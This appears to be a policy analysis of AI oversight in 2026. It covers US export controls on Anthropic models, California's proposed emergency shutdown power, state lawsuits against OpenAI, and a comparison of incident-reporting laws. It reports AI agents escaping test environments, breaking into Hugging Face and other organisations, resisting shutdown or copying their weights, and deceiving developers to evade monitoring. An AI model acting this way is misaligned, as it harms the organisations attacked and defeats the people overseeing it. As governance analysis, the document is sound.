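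The government eased the order on 26 June, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The order had lasted 18 days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began returning on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not say what they had tested or whether Anthropic had changed anything.

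Lutnick's word "approve" is awkward for the government because, ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an executive order on early testing that expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Export controls gave officials something close to a licensing power over this one model, without published criteria. OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but, as CNA reports, objected to "the government picking the customers".

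The order let officials stop a public model in the week of its release. Under the European procedure, the Commission could probably have acted that quickly only by skipping most of its usual steps. Anthropic could switch the models off and later restore them because it had kept the weights on its own servers. If it had published the weights, foreigners with copies could have kept using the models.

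But the order addressed who could use the models, and a model that can hack into banks is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. The order would also have allowed Anthropic's American employees to keep using Fable 5 internally, even to help build the next model, so a government worried about loss of control would need a different power.

### California's proposed emergency shutdown

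On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a way to shut down dangerous models. A bill he vetoed two years earlier would have required developers to build a "kill switch", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The recommendations have no legal force. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that they need legislation to take effect and that California currently has no power of this kind.

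#### State standards and licensed evaluators

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework. Under the proposal, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, and large developers would undergo independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

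Independent, state-licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and assess companies continuously. They would have access to the necessary staff and information and would give regulators their unredacted findings. This would make the shutdown power more useful, because officials would already know something about a model when an emergency began.

Keeping evaluators independent is difficult. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The news organisation CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lacked independence or expertise. The report also recommends considering a system in which officials, rather than companies, assign evaluators to each job.

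Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, strongly supports the plan. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he stresses that companies would have to prove they complied, and that a court could forbid further development until they did. That would constrain developers much more than SB 53's penalties, which a large developer can simply pay.

Some of this rests on existing California laws. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. He has told agencies to speed up work on both. Neither law gives officials the proposed power to shut down a model.

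#### How a shutdown order would work

Each large developer would first have to prepare a shutdown plan and let an independent evaluator test it. The plan would cover ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, including on cloud providers' servers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Evaluators would look for ways a shutdown could fail. For example, a model might resist it or copy its weights to another machine, or an outsider might gain access to the controls.

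The developer would normally contain any problem itself. The state could issue an order only if the developer was refusing or failing to act and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer would have to obey immediately. It could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but the order would bind it until a judge decided otherwise.

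Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. For instance, if agents were attacking websites through a web-browsing tool, the state might order the company to disconnect the tool and leave ordinary chat running. It could suspend the whole model if the agents had other ways to reach the websites. The state would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident and update its guidance.

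According to the plan itself, a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. Testing the shutdown before release is therefore particularly valuable, because an evaluator might find that the company could not stop a partner's copy. Testing the company's controls would not solve the problem for a model with published weights, so legislators would have to set conditions on publishing the weights.

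#### Limits on AI that builds AI

The report also covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Every quarter, large developers would report how they divide their computing power, including the share they devote to automated AI research. The state could cap this share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for automated research could slow work that no shutdown can reverse, because discoveries made with one model's help carry over to its successor. But the company could still expand that research by adding computing power. Suppose it has 100 units and uses 30 of them for automated research. If the state limits the share to 20 per cent and the company then doubles its total to 200 units, it may use 40, more than before the cap. An absolute limit would prevent this, although officials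 would have to revise it as hardware and algorithms improved.

Wiblin points out that AI research is hard to define, so a company could relabel it as something else. An agent that fixes a bug in a training program may be doing routine maintenance or helping to build the next model, and often both. The quarterly reports would also give officials figures up to three months old, so they would need a faster way to get current numbers before imposing a cap.

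#### When the plan could become law

The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor in January. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supportive reactions, Becerra promises to put standards, verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He does not mention the cap on automated research, which Wiblin considers the most important part of the plan and worries legislators will drop.

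| Route | Votes needed | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority in both houses | January 2028 |
| Bill from a special session | Simple majority in both houses | About three months after the session ends |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of both houses | The day the governor signs it |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, enough to pass an urgency bill, but a few reluctant members could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. A law passed in a special session that ended on 31 March 2027 would take effect around the end of June. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, wants the governor to call a special session or to use existing powers in the meantime.

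If a law passed, the state would not immediately have evaluators who could judge an emergency. Wiblin warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth, and that the agencies need money to hire. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the shutdown proposal to be of little use but changed his mind when he read it. He notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators.

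### Objections to a shutdown power

Officials could shut down a harmless model by mistake. In the first hours of an incident, they may have only a few logs and a company's account of them, and it can be hard to tell an escaping agent from one following a badly written instruction. The requirement for compelling evidence should prevent some mistakes, but it could also make officials wait too long. A wrongly suspended model can return to service, as Fable 5 did, but there is no way to undo an agent's theft of data. This favours a low threshold for brief, narrow measures and a much higher one for suspending a whole model.

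Companies also object to obeying an order before a court has heard them, and Wiblin expects them to challenge the power as a violation of due process. American law has long allowed such orders in emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal mining law that let inspectors halt a dangerous operation immediately, with a hearing afterwards. But the hearing has to come soon to be useful. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, so a court that took a month would have ruled after the suspension ended. California's legislature could set a deadline of a few days in the law.

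Shutting down a model may harm people who depend on it. A hospital might use it to process records, and security teams might need it to repair flaws that attackers are exploiting. The Fable 5 suspension hurt more people than the order named, because Anthropic evidently had no quick way to exclude only foreign nationals. A company can avoid some of this harm if it can switch users to an older model. The shutdown plans that California proposes could include a tested fallback for essential services, and an evaluator could check that it worked.

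It is less clear whether one state can control models used around the world. If California's order covered only users in California, an escaped agent could keep attacking from a server in Texas, but if it covered everyone, the company could argue that the state was regulating business beyond its borders. Wiblin replies that the law can apply, within limits, to companies that do business in California, and that developers could not realistically move all their researchers elsewhere in a few months. In 2023, the Supreme Court also upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. A worldwide shutdown order would go much further, and nobody knows how the courts would treat it.

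Congress could override the state, or create a national power that made the question less important. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would displace only state rules weaker than its own. The proposed federal Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models and cut off risky accounts. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the secretary of homeland security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Over 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 order, fines could reach $360 million.

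A federal law would reach every US developer but would place the decision with one administration. The administration that issued the Fable 5 order published neither its evidence nor its test for lifting the controls. Any shutdown power, state or federal, would be easier to trust if officials had to publish their reasons for using it within a few days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

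### What investigations and lawsuits can stop

Officials who lack a shutdown power can still use general consumer protection and nuisance law. In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation does not restrict any model. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but it has to go to federal court to enforce a demand that a company refuses or to halt a practice quickly.

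The FTC's cases often end in settlements that bind a company for years, and a settlement can require the company to delete a model. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' pictures. But a frontier developer may have replaced a model long before a settlement requires its deletion, and may have trained newer models on the old model's output.

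California's case against OpenAI shows that even a fast lawsuit can take months to file. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By then, 118 days after the disclosure, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two more models. It had also paused training, then resumed reinforcement learning the day after Bonta sent the subpoena.

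California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he says it publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

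OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided the dispute.

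Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the public nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The orders would matter more than the penalties because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its next models.

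Courts can take weeks to rule even on a request for an emergency order. Florida's September motion for such an order against OpenAI was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They are also seeking an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

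Four non-profit groups have asked for the broadest order, which would bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. They sued the five companies in San Francisco on 12 November, as National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports. Suing all five partly answers the objection that a case against one developer helps its rivals. But the judge would be deciding national AI policy under a state unfair competition law, and would probably want much stronger evidence about each company than the plaintiffs can get before the companies hand over their records.

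The search for such evidence may be the most useful part of these cases in the short term. A court can order a company to preserve and produce records, and punish it if it refuses. If the records reveal a danger in a model that is still in use, officials could ask the judge for a narrow emergency order, such as one to disconnect agents from the internet until someone has checked the monitoring. A judge would be more likely to grant that than an order to stop all development.

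## Incident reporting rules and their deadlines

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but usually only months after the event. Incident reporting laws set deadlines meant to get the main facts to officials within days. How much sooner officials get those facts depends on what counts as an incident, what triggers the deadline and who receives the report.

### The rules compared

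California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
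- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine find that SB 315's definitions closely follow those in the other two laws.

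The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns that phrase into deadlines that vary with the type of harm. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, property or the environment. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. The law firm attributes its figures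 to the Act, but for general-purpose models they come from the Code.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| What counts | The four kinds of event above | The same four | Closely follows the other states | The Act's list of serious harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
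| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning of the incident | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
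| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Is it public? | No; anonymised annual report from 2027 | No; anonymised annual report from 2028 | Some reports exempt from disclosure; anonymised report from 2028 | Not automatically |
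| What the recipient may do | Review it and pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government | Review it and pass it to other government bodies | The attorney general may seek penalties for breaches of the law | Demand information, evaluate the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, the recipients come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The trigger comes from *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. The disclosure rules come from Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which appeared before the governor signed the bill.

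No federal law fills the gaps. Several bills in Congress would require incident reports, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that none has passed.

### Waiting for harm

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. If a thief copies a model's weights and offers them for sale, the company doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it leads to death or injury, even though nobody can reverse it. The company may have known about the theft for months by then.

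The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. It applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Taken literally, the rule requires the event to already meet the definition of such an incident, so a theft that is about to cause deaths might not trigger the 24-hour deadline. The deadline is meant to cover companies that hesitate, since a sensible company would call the police anyway.

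The fourth category, deception, can provide a warning before harm occurs, but it is narrow. The model must deceive its own developer, so an agent that only tricks another company's security system doesn't qualify. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving harm on a very large scale. The developer first judges whether an event qualifies, and officials may never hear of one it leaves out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also doesn't require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

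New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft or escape of a model. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the compromise used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. The final law covers the same small set of events as California's, but its reporting deadline is about a fifth as long.

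The EU Code does better on stolen weights, because their theft can count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt. But it is not always clear when an incident is serious enough to report, which gives providers some leeway. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves open.

### When the clock starts

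None of these deadlines starts at the event, so a company that takes 60 days to notice an intrusion can still report on time. Legislators could discourage slow detection by starting the deadline when a company with reasonable monitoring would have noticed. American health privacy rules similarly treat a data breach as discovered once the organisation would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence. To apply such a rule to AI companies, regulators would need some idea of what counts as reasonable monitoring of AI agents.

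Which event starts the reporting period also matters after the company notices something. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on day 1. On day 6, the company's engineers establish that its model carried out a cyberattack, and on day 12 its lawyers conclude that the attack meets the legal definition.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if discovery means knowing the facts | Day 6 | Day 21 |
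| SB 53, if discovery includes the legal conclusion | Day 12 | Day 27 |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Day 6 | Day 9 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Day 6 | Day 11 |

The example assumes that the attack is reportable under every rule. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a cautious company would count from day 6 and a less cautious one might argue for day 12. New York's law is clearer because it mentions facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. It doesn't specify that the earlier of its two triggers applies, but the National Law Review advises developers not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation. It also suggests that staff record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them. These records would also help the attorney general show when a company had formed a reasonable belief, which would otherwise be hard.

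New York's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but only large developers face the law's penalties for failing to report. A smaller company with a very capable model could therefore miss the deadline without facing those penalties.

### Who learns of the incident

A company may be more willing to describe an unrepaired flaw in a confidential report, because attackers cannot read it. But confidentiality also keeps other developers from learning about the flaw. Suppose two companies use the same isolation software, and an agent at one of them finds a way out. That company reports this to California within 15 days. The second company may keep running agents in the same software, because nothing in SB 53 requires anyone to warn it.

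The annual public reports may help legislators see trends, but engineers will rarely learn from them what to repair, because the reports are too slow and too general. If the Office of Emergency Services reviews an incident on 5 January 2027, it doesn't have to include it in a report until 1 January 2028, 361 days later. The office will also anonymise the information and combine it with information about other incidents.

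Developers can also share information with each other voluntarily. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how they have put the agreement into practice. A company can warn the others within hours, but it may not want to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure.

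SB 53 gives California's office no express power to demand more details about an incident or to order a fix. The office can pass a report to someone with more authority, which takes time. The European Commission can use a report to start the procedure described earlier, but it may still need weeks to decide.

A federal reporting law could speed up or slow down the states' access to information. California and New York may both let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California officials might therefore have to rely on federal authorities to tell them about an incident in their own state.

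### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, proposes seven changes to the state and European rules. Kara wrote it after the Hugging Face intrusion, which California officials said did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI notified the EU.

The first recommendation is to include near misses in reporting rules. Officials could then learn from an earlier event, though no single report would arrive sooner. Suppose an agent almost breaks into a bank's payment system on day 0, and another succeeds through the same flaw on day 40. If the company notices each event immediately, a 72-hour rule that covers only harm requires a report by day 43. A rule that also covers near misses requires one by day 3, leaving 37 days to prevent the break-in.

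It is hard to decide which incidents a reporting rule should leave out. The definition of a near miss in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), read broadly, would include every forbidden command that a filter blocks. A company running many thousands of agents could then produce more reports than any office could read. A narrower rule might require a prompt report when an agent gets past at least one safeguard and reaches a system it was not allowed to touch, and let the company report other near misses as totals. This rule would miss some useful warnings, but officials would have a chance of noticing the important ones.

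Kara also wants the rules to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws already cover some incidents from internal use, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. However, few such incidents meet the harm threshold, and the exception for deliberate tests of deception excludes some that do. Incidents that companies don't have to report have no reporting deadline, so covering them could shorten delays more than any cut to the existing deadlines. It would also bring warnings before the company releases the model.

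Tracing agents to their developers more reliably would shorten the detection delay. A company under attack may see only commands from an unfamiliar server and be unable to tell whether a person or an agent sent them. If it could trace the agent to a developer, it could alert that developer the same day. But an agent trying to avoid detection might remove or fake the identifying information, so tracing would have to rely partly on records the agent cannot change.

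Preserving data would mainly shorten the assessment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a developing incident are often scattered and short-lived, and may be lost by the time the provider notices it. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an intrusion 45 days after it began, it has lost the records of the first two weeks. Investigators may then take longer to reconstruct events and still get the cause wrong. Kara recommends specifying which data developers must keep. Detailed logs are expensive to store and may contain customers' private messages, so a rule could set a short retention period for ordinary activity and a much longer one for anything connected with a suspected incident.

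Safe harbours would protect companies from some penalties if they reported early and candidly. They should shorten reporting delays, because lawyers would have less reason to argue for days about whether an event qualifies. They might also improve detection, since staff who expect punishment for every discovery may not look very hard. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company that reports could still be fined. One risk of safe harbours is that a company could run a reckless test and then report it promptly to avoid the consequences. Legislators could exclude deliberate violations from the protection and leave victims free to sue. Kara suggests a pilot, which makes sense because nobody knows how much protection companies would need before they reported more.

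The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigation will often take longer than the company's own review, so it may not produce an answer before the next release. But it can spare officials from reconstructing the company's account themselves, and it may find a cause the company overlooked. Temporary safeguards should not have to wait for the final findings.

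The last recommendation is to require plans for fixing failures, follow-up checks and the sharing of lessons across the industry. Deadlines for repairs could shorten the response, and shared lessons would help other developers detect the same problem. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that no one had discovered or disclosed. Some of those firms evidently had the records but had not known what to look for.

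### Speed, accuracy and reporting in stages

A short deadline can produce an incomplete or inaccurate report. After two days, engineers may not know which model was responsible, whether it is still active or how it got past the safeguards. The people who understand the system best may have to choose between stopping the model and answering officials' questions. If the first account is wrong, officials may restrict a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running.

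Short deadlines also lead companies to report events that turn out to be trivial. If an office receives 40 reports a month and each takes one analyst three days to assess, it needs six analysts working 20 days a month to assess them all. If only four of the reports are serious, one of them may go unread while the analysts assess trivial ones. Singer and colleagues treat triage, or sorting reports by urgency, as one of the choices California has to make early in implementing SB 53. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

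Companies usually report incidents in two stages. They send a brief notice as soon as they have good reason to suspect an incident, then a fuller report when they understand what happened. The California and New York laws require only four facts in an incident report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. A company should be able to write this in an hour. Both laws allow the company to amend the report later, but neither requires it.

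The EU Code also commits signatories to reporting after the first report. They must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report that includes the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), so companies should not have to decide on a format during an emergency.

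A staged system helps only if officials can act on the first notice. In the earlier example, where the company notices a problem on day 9 and plans a release on day 20, a 48-hour notice would arrive by day 11, while a full report under a 15-day deadline could arrive as late as day 24, after the release. The first notice should therefore include whether the model is still running and when the company plans its next release, neither of which the state laws require. Officials could then decide which reports to read first.

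Companies might still worry that a mistake in an early report will count against them. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Regulators could also help by saying publicly that they expect first notices to contain errors.

### How aviation reports accidents and near misses

In the United States, an aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire. The operator must file a written report on an accident within 10 days. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. The NTSB investigates and publishes its findings, but the power to ground an aircraft type belongs to the Federal Aviation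 Administration (FAA).

EU aviation rules cover a wider range of events and set deadlines in stages. A pilot or engineer has 72 hours to report an occurrence that endangered an aircraft, or could have if left uncorrected. The organisation then has 72 hours after becoming aware of the event to tell the authority, so the authority learns of a near miss within about six days of somebody noticing it. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send any preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and should normally send the final results within three months.

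The crash of TWA Flight 514 shows why companies need to share reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, the plane descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

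The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Since the following year, the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details, then sends out alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or pilots with a recent violation. This is close to the safe harbour Kara wants to test for AI.

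Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to measure how much the reports contributed, because engines, cockpit warning systems and training improved over the same period. Regulators also cannot tell from voluntary reports how common a hazard is, because pilots choose what to report. There is better evidence that the system collects information regulators would otherwise lack. Pilots now file tens of thousands of reports a year, many about mistakes that only the crew knew about.

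Fast reporting did not prevent the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, was known worldwide within hours, and the FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots nine days later. But airlines kept flying the aircraft, and another crashed in Ethiopia 132 days after the first. Almost all of that time was spent assessing the cause and deciding what to do.

AI incidents can also be harder to detect than a missing aircraft, since an agent can copy a database without anyone noticing. An AI reporting rule modelled on aviation would therefore have to rely more on the company's own monitoring. It might also need to protect individual engineers who report incidents, since American airlines learned about many near misses from pilots rather than from managers.

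### California's proposal for 48 hours

California's November recommendations would cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and expand incident reporting to government agencies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The change would need new legislation, as would the shutdown power.

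The shorter deadline could save up to 13 days, which might be enough for officials to ask for a delay before a release. Whether it would make California faster than New York depends on when the 48 hours start. In the example with the lawyers, starting on day 6 would make the report due by day 8, one day before New York's. If the company could wait for its lawyers to finish on day 12, the report would be due on day 14, five days after New York's. The change would help more if California also adopted New York's reasonable-belief trigger.

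Which events the law covers matters even more. If it still required death or injury in most cases, officials would get fast reports, but mostly about the few incidents that had already caused serious harm. Expanded reporting could correct this, especially if it included near misses and escapes during tests. The shorter deadline would also be easier to justify if the first notice stayed brief and the company had, say, 15 days to provide a fuller account. Otherwise, companies might spend the 48 hours on legal drafting instead of containing the model.

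The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. An outside tester is sometimes the first to see an incident and may know that the company has missed its reporting deadline, but a tester who fears losing the contract has little reason to speak up.

### Incidents outside the frontier companies

Matias and Zhang object that the rules focus on companies that train the largest models. A compute threshold is a poor guide to an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use or where somebody has installed it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. Such a model might fall below the compute threshold, in which case its developer would not have to report damage caused by the worm. SB 53 encourages reports about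 smaller models but does not require them.

The developer of an open-weight model may learn of an incident only from the news, in which case a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer finds out is of little use. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which could include the businesses that host a model, build agents with it or use those agents. For example, a hospital whose scheduling agent starts deleting patient records would notice long before the company that trained the underlying model.

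They describe the RAISE Act as requiring regular audits. The amended law does not, but their criticism of its scope still applies. They also point out that there are no agreed standards for AI incidents or for analysing them afterwards. Without such standards, a hospital and a software company may describe the same failure so differently that officials do not connect the two reports.

The case for a narrow rule is partly that it limits the reporting burden. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, while accepting that their models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new laws. Matias and Zhang note that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026. If every business using one had 48 hours to report every malfunction, most reports would probably concern lost emails and failed bookings. It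 would be better to apply mandatory deadlines to agents that can do serious damage, whoever trained the model, and offer everyone else a simple voluntary form. The state portals could accept both kinds of report, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let members of the public report incidents, although officials are required to review only those from developers.

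## How long outsiders waited to learn of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems and acted on public websites without permission, mostly during training or testing. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of these incidents clearly met the state laws' narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Developers therefore largely decided when to tell anyone, and some outsiders waited more than three months to find out.

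| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Those affected learned | Regulator learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Noticed the attack itself; learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | EU: date unknown | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September (Australian government) | By 23 September |
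| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Unknown, but weeks before 5 September | Unknown | EU: date unknown | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown, probably late July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Unknown | By 9 October |
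| Google: three companies | May | Unknown, probably late July | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 9 October |
| UK AISI: its own test runs | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | A government body ran the tests | About a week later |

Most of these dates come from the companies. "Unknown" means that neither they nor the press coverage discussed below gives a date.

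### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on their ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

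The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own commands there and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

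OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, in an alert that did not mention Hugging Face, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. While investigating the alert on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

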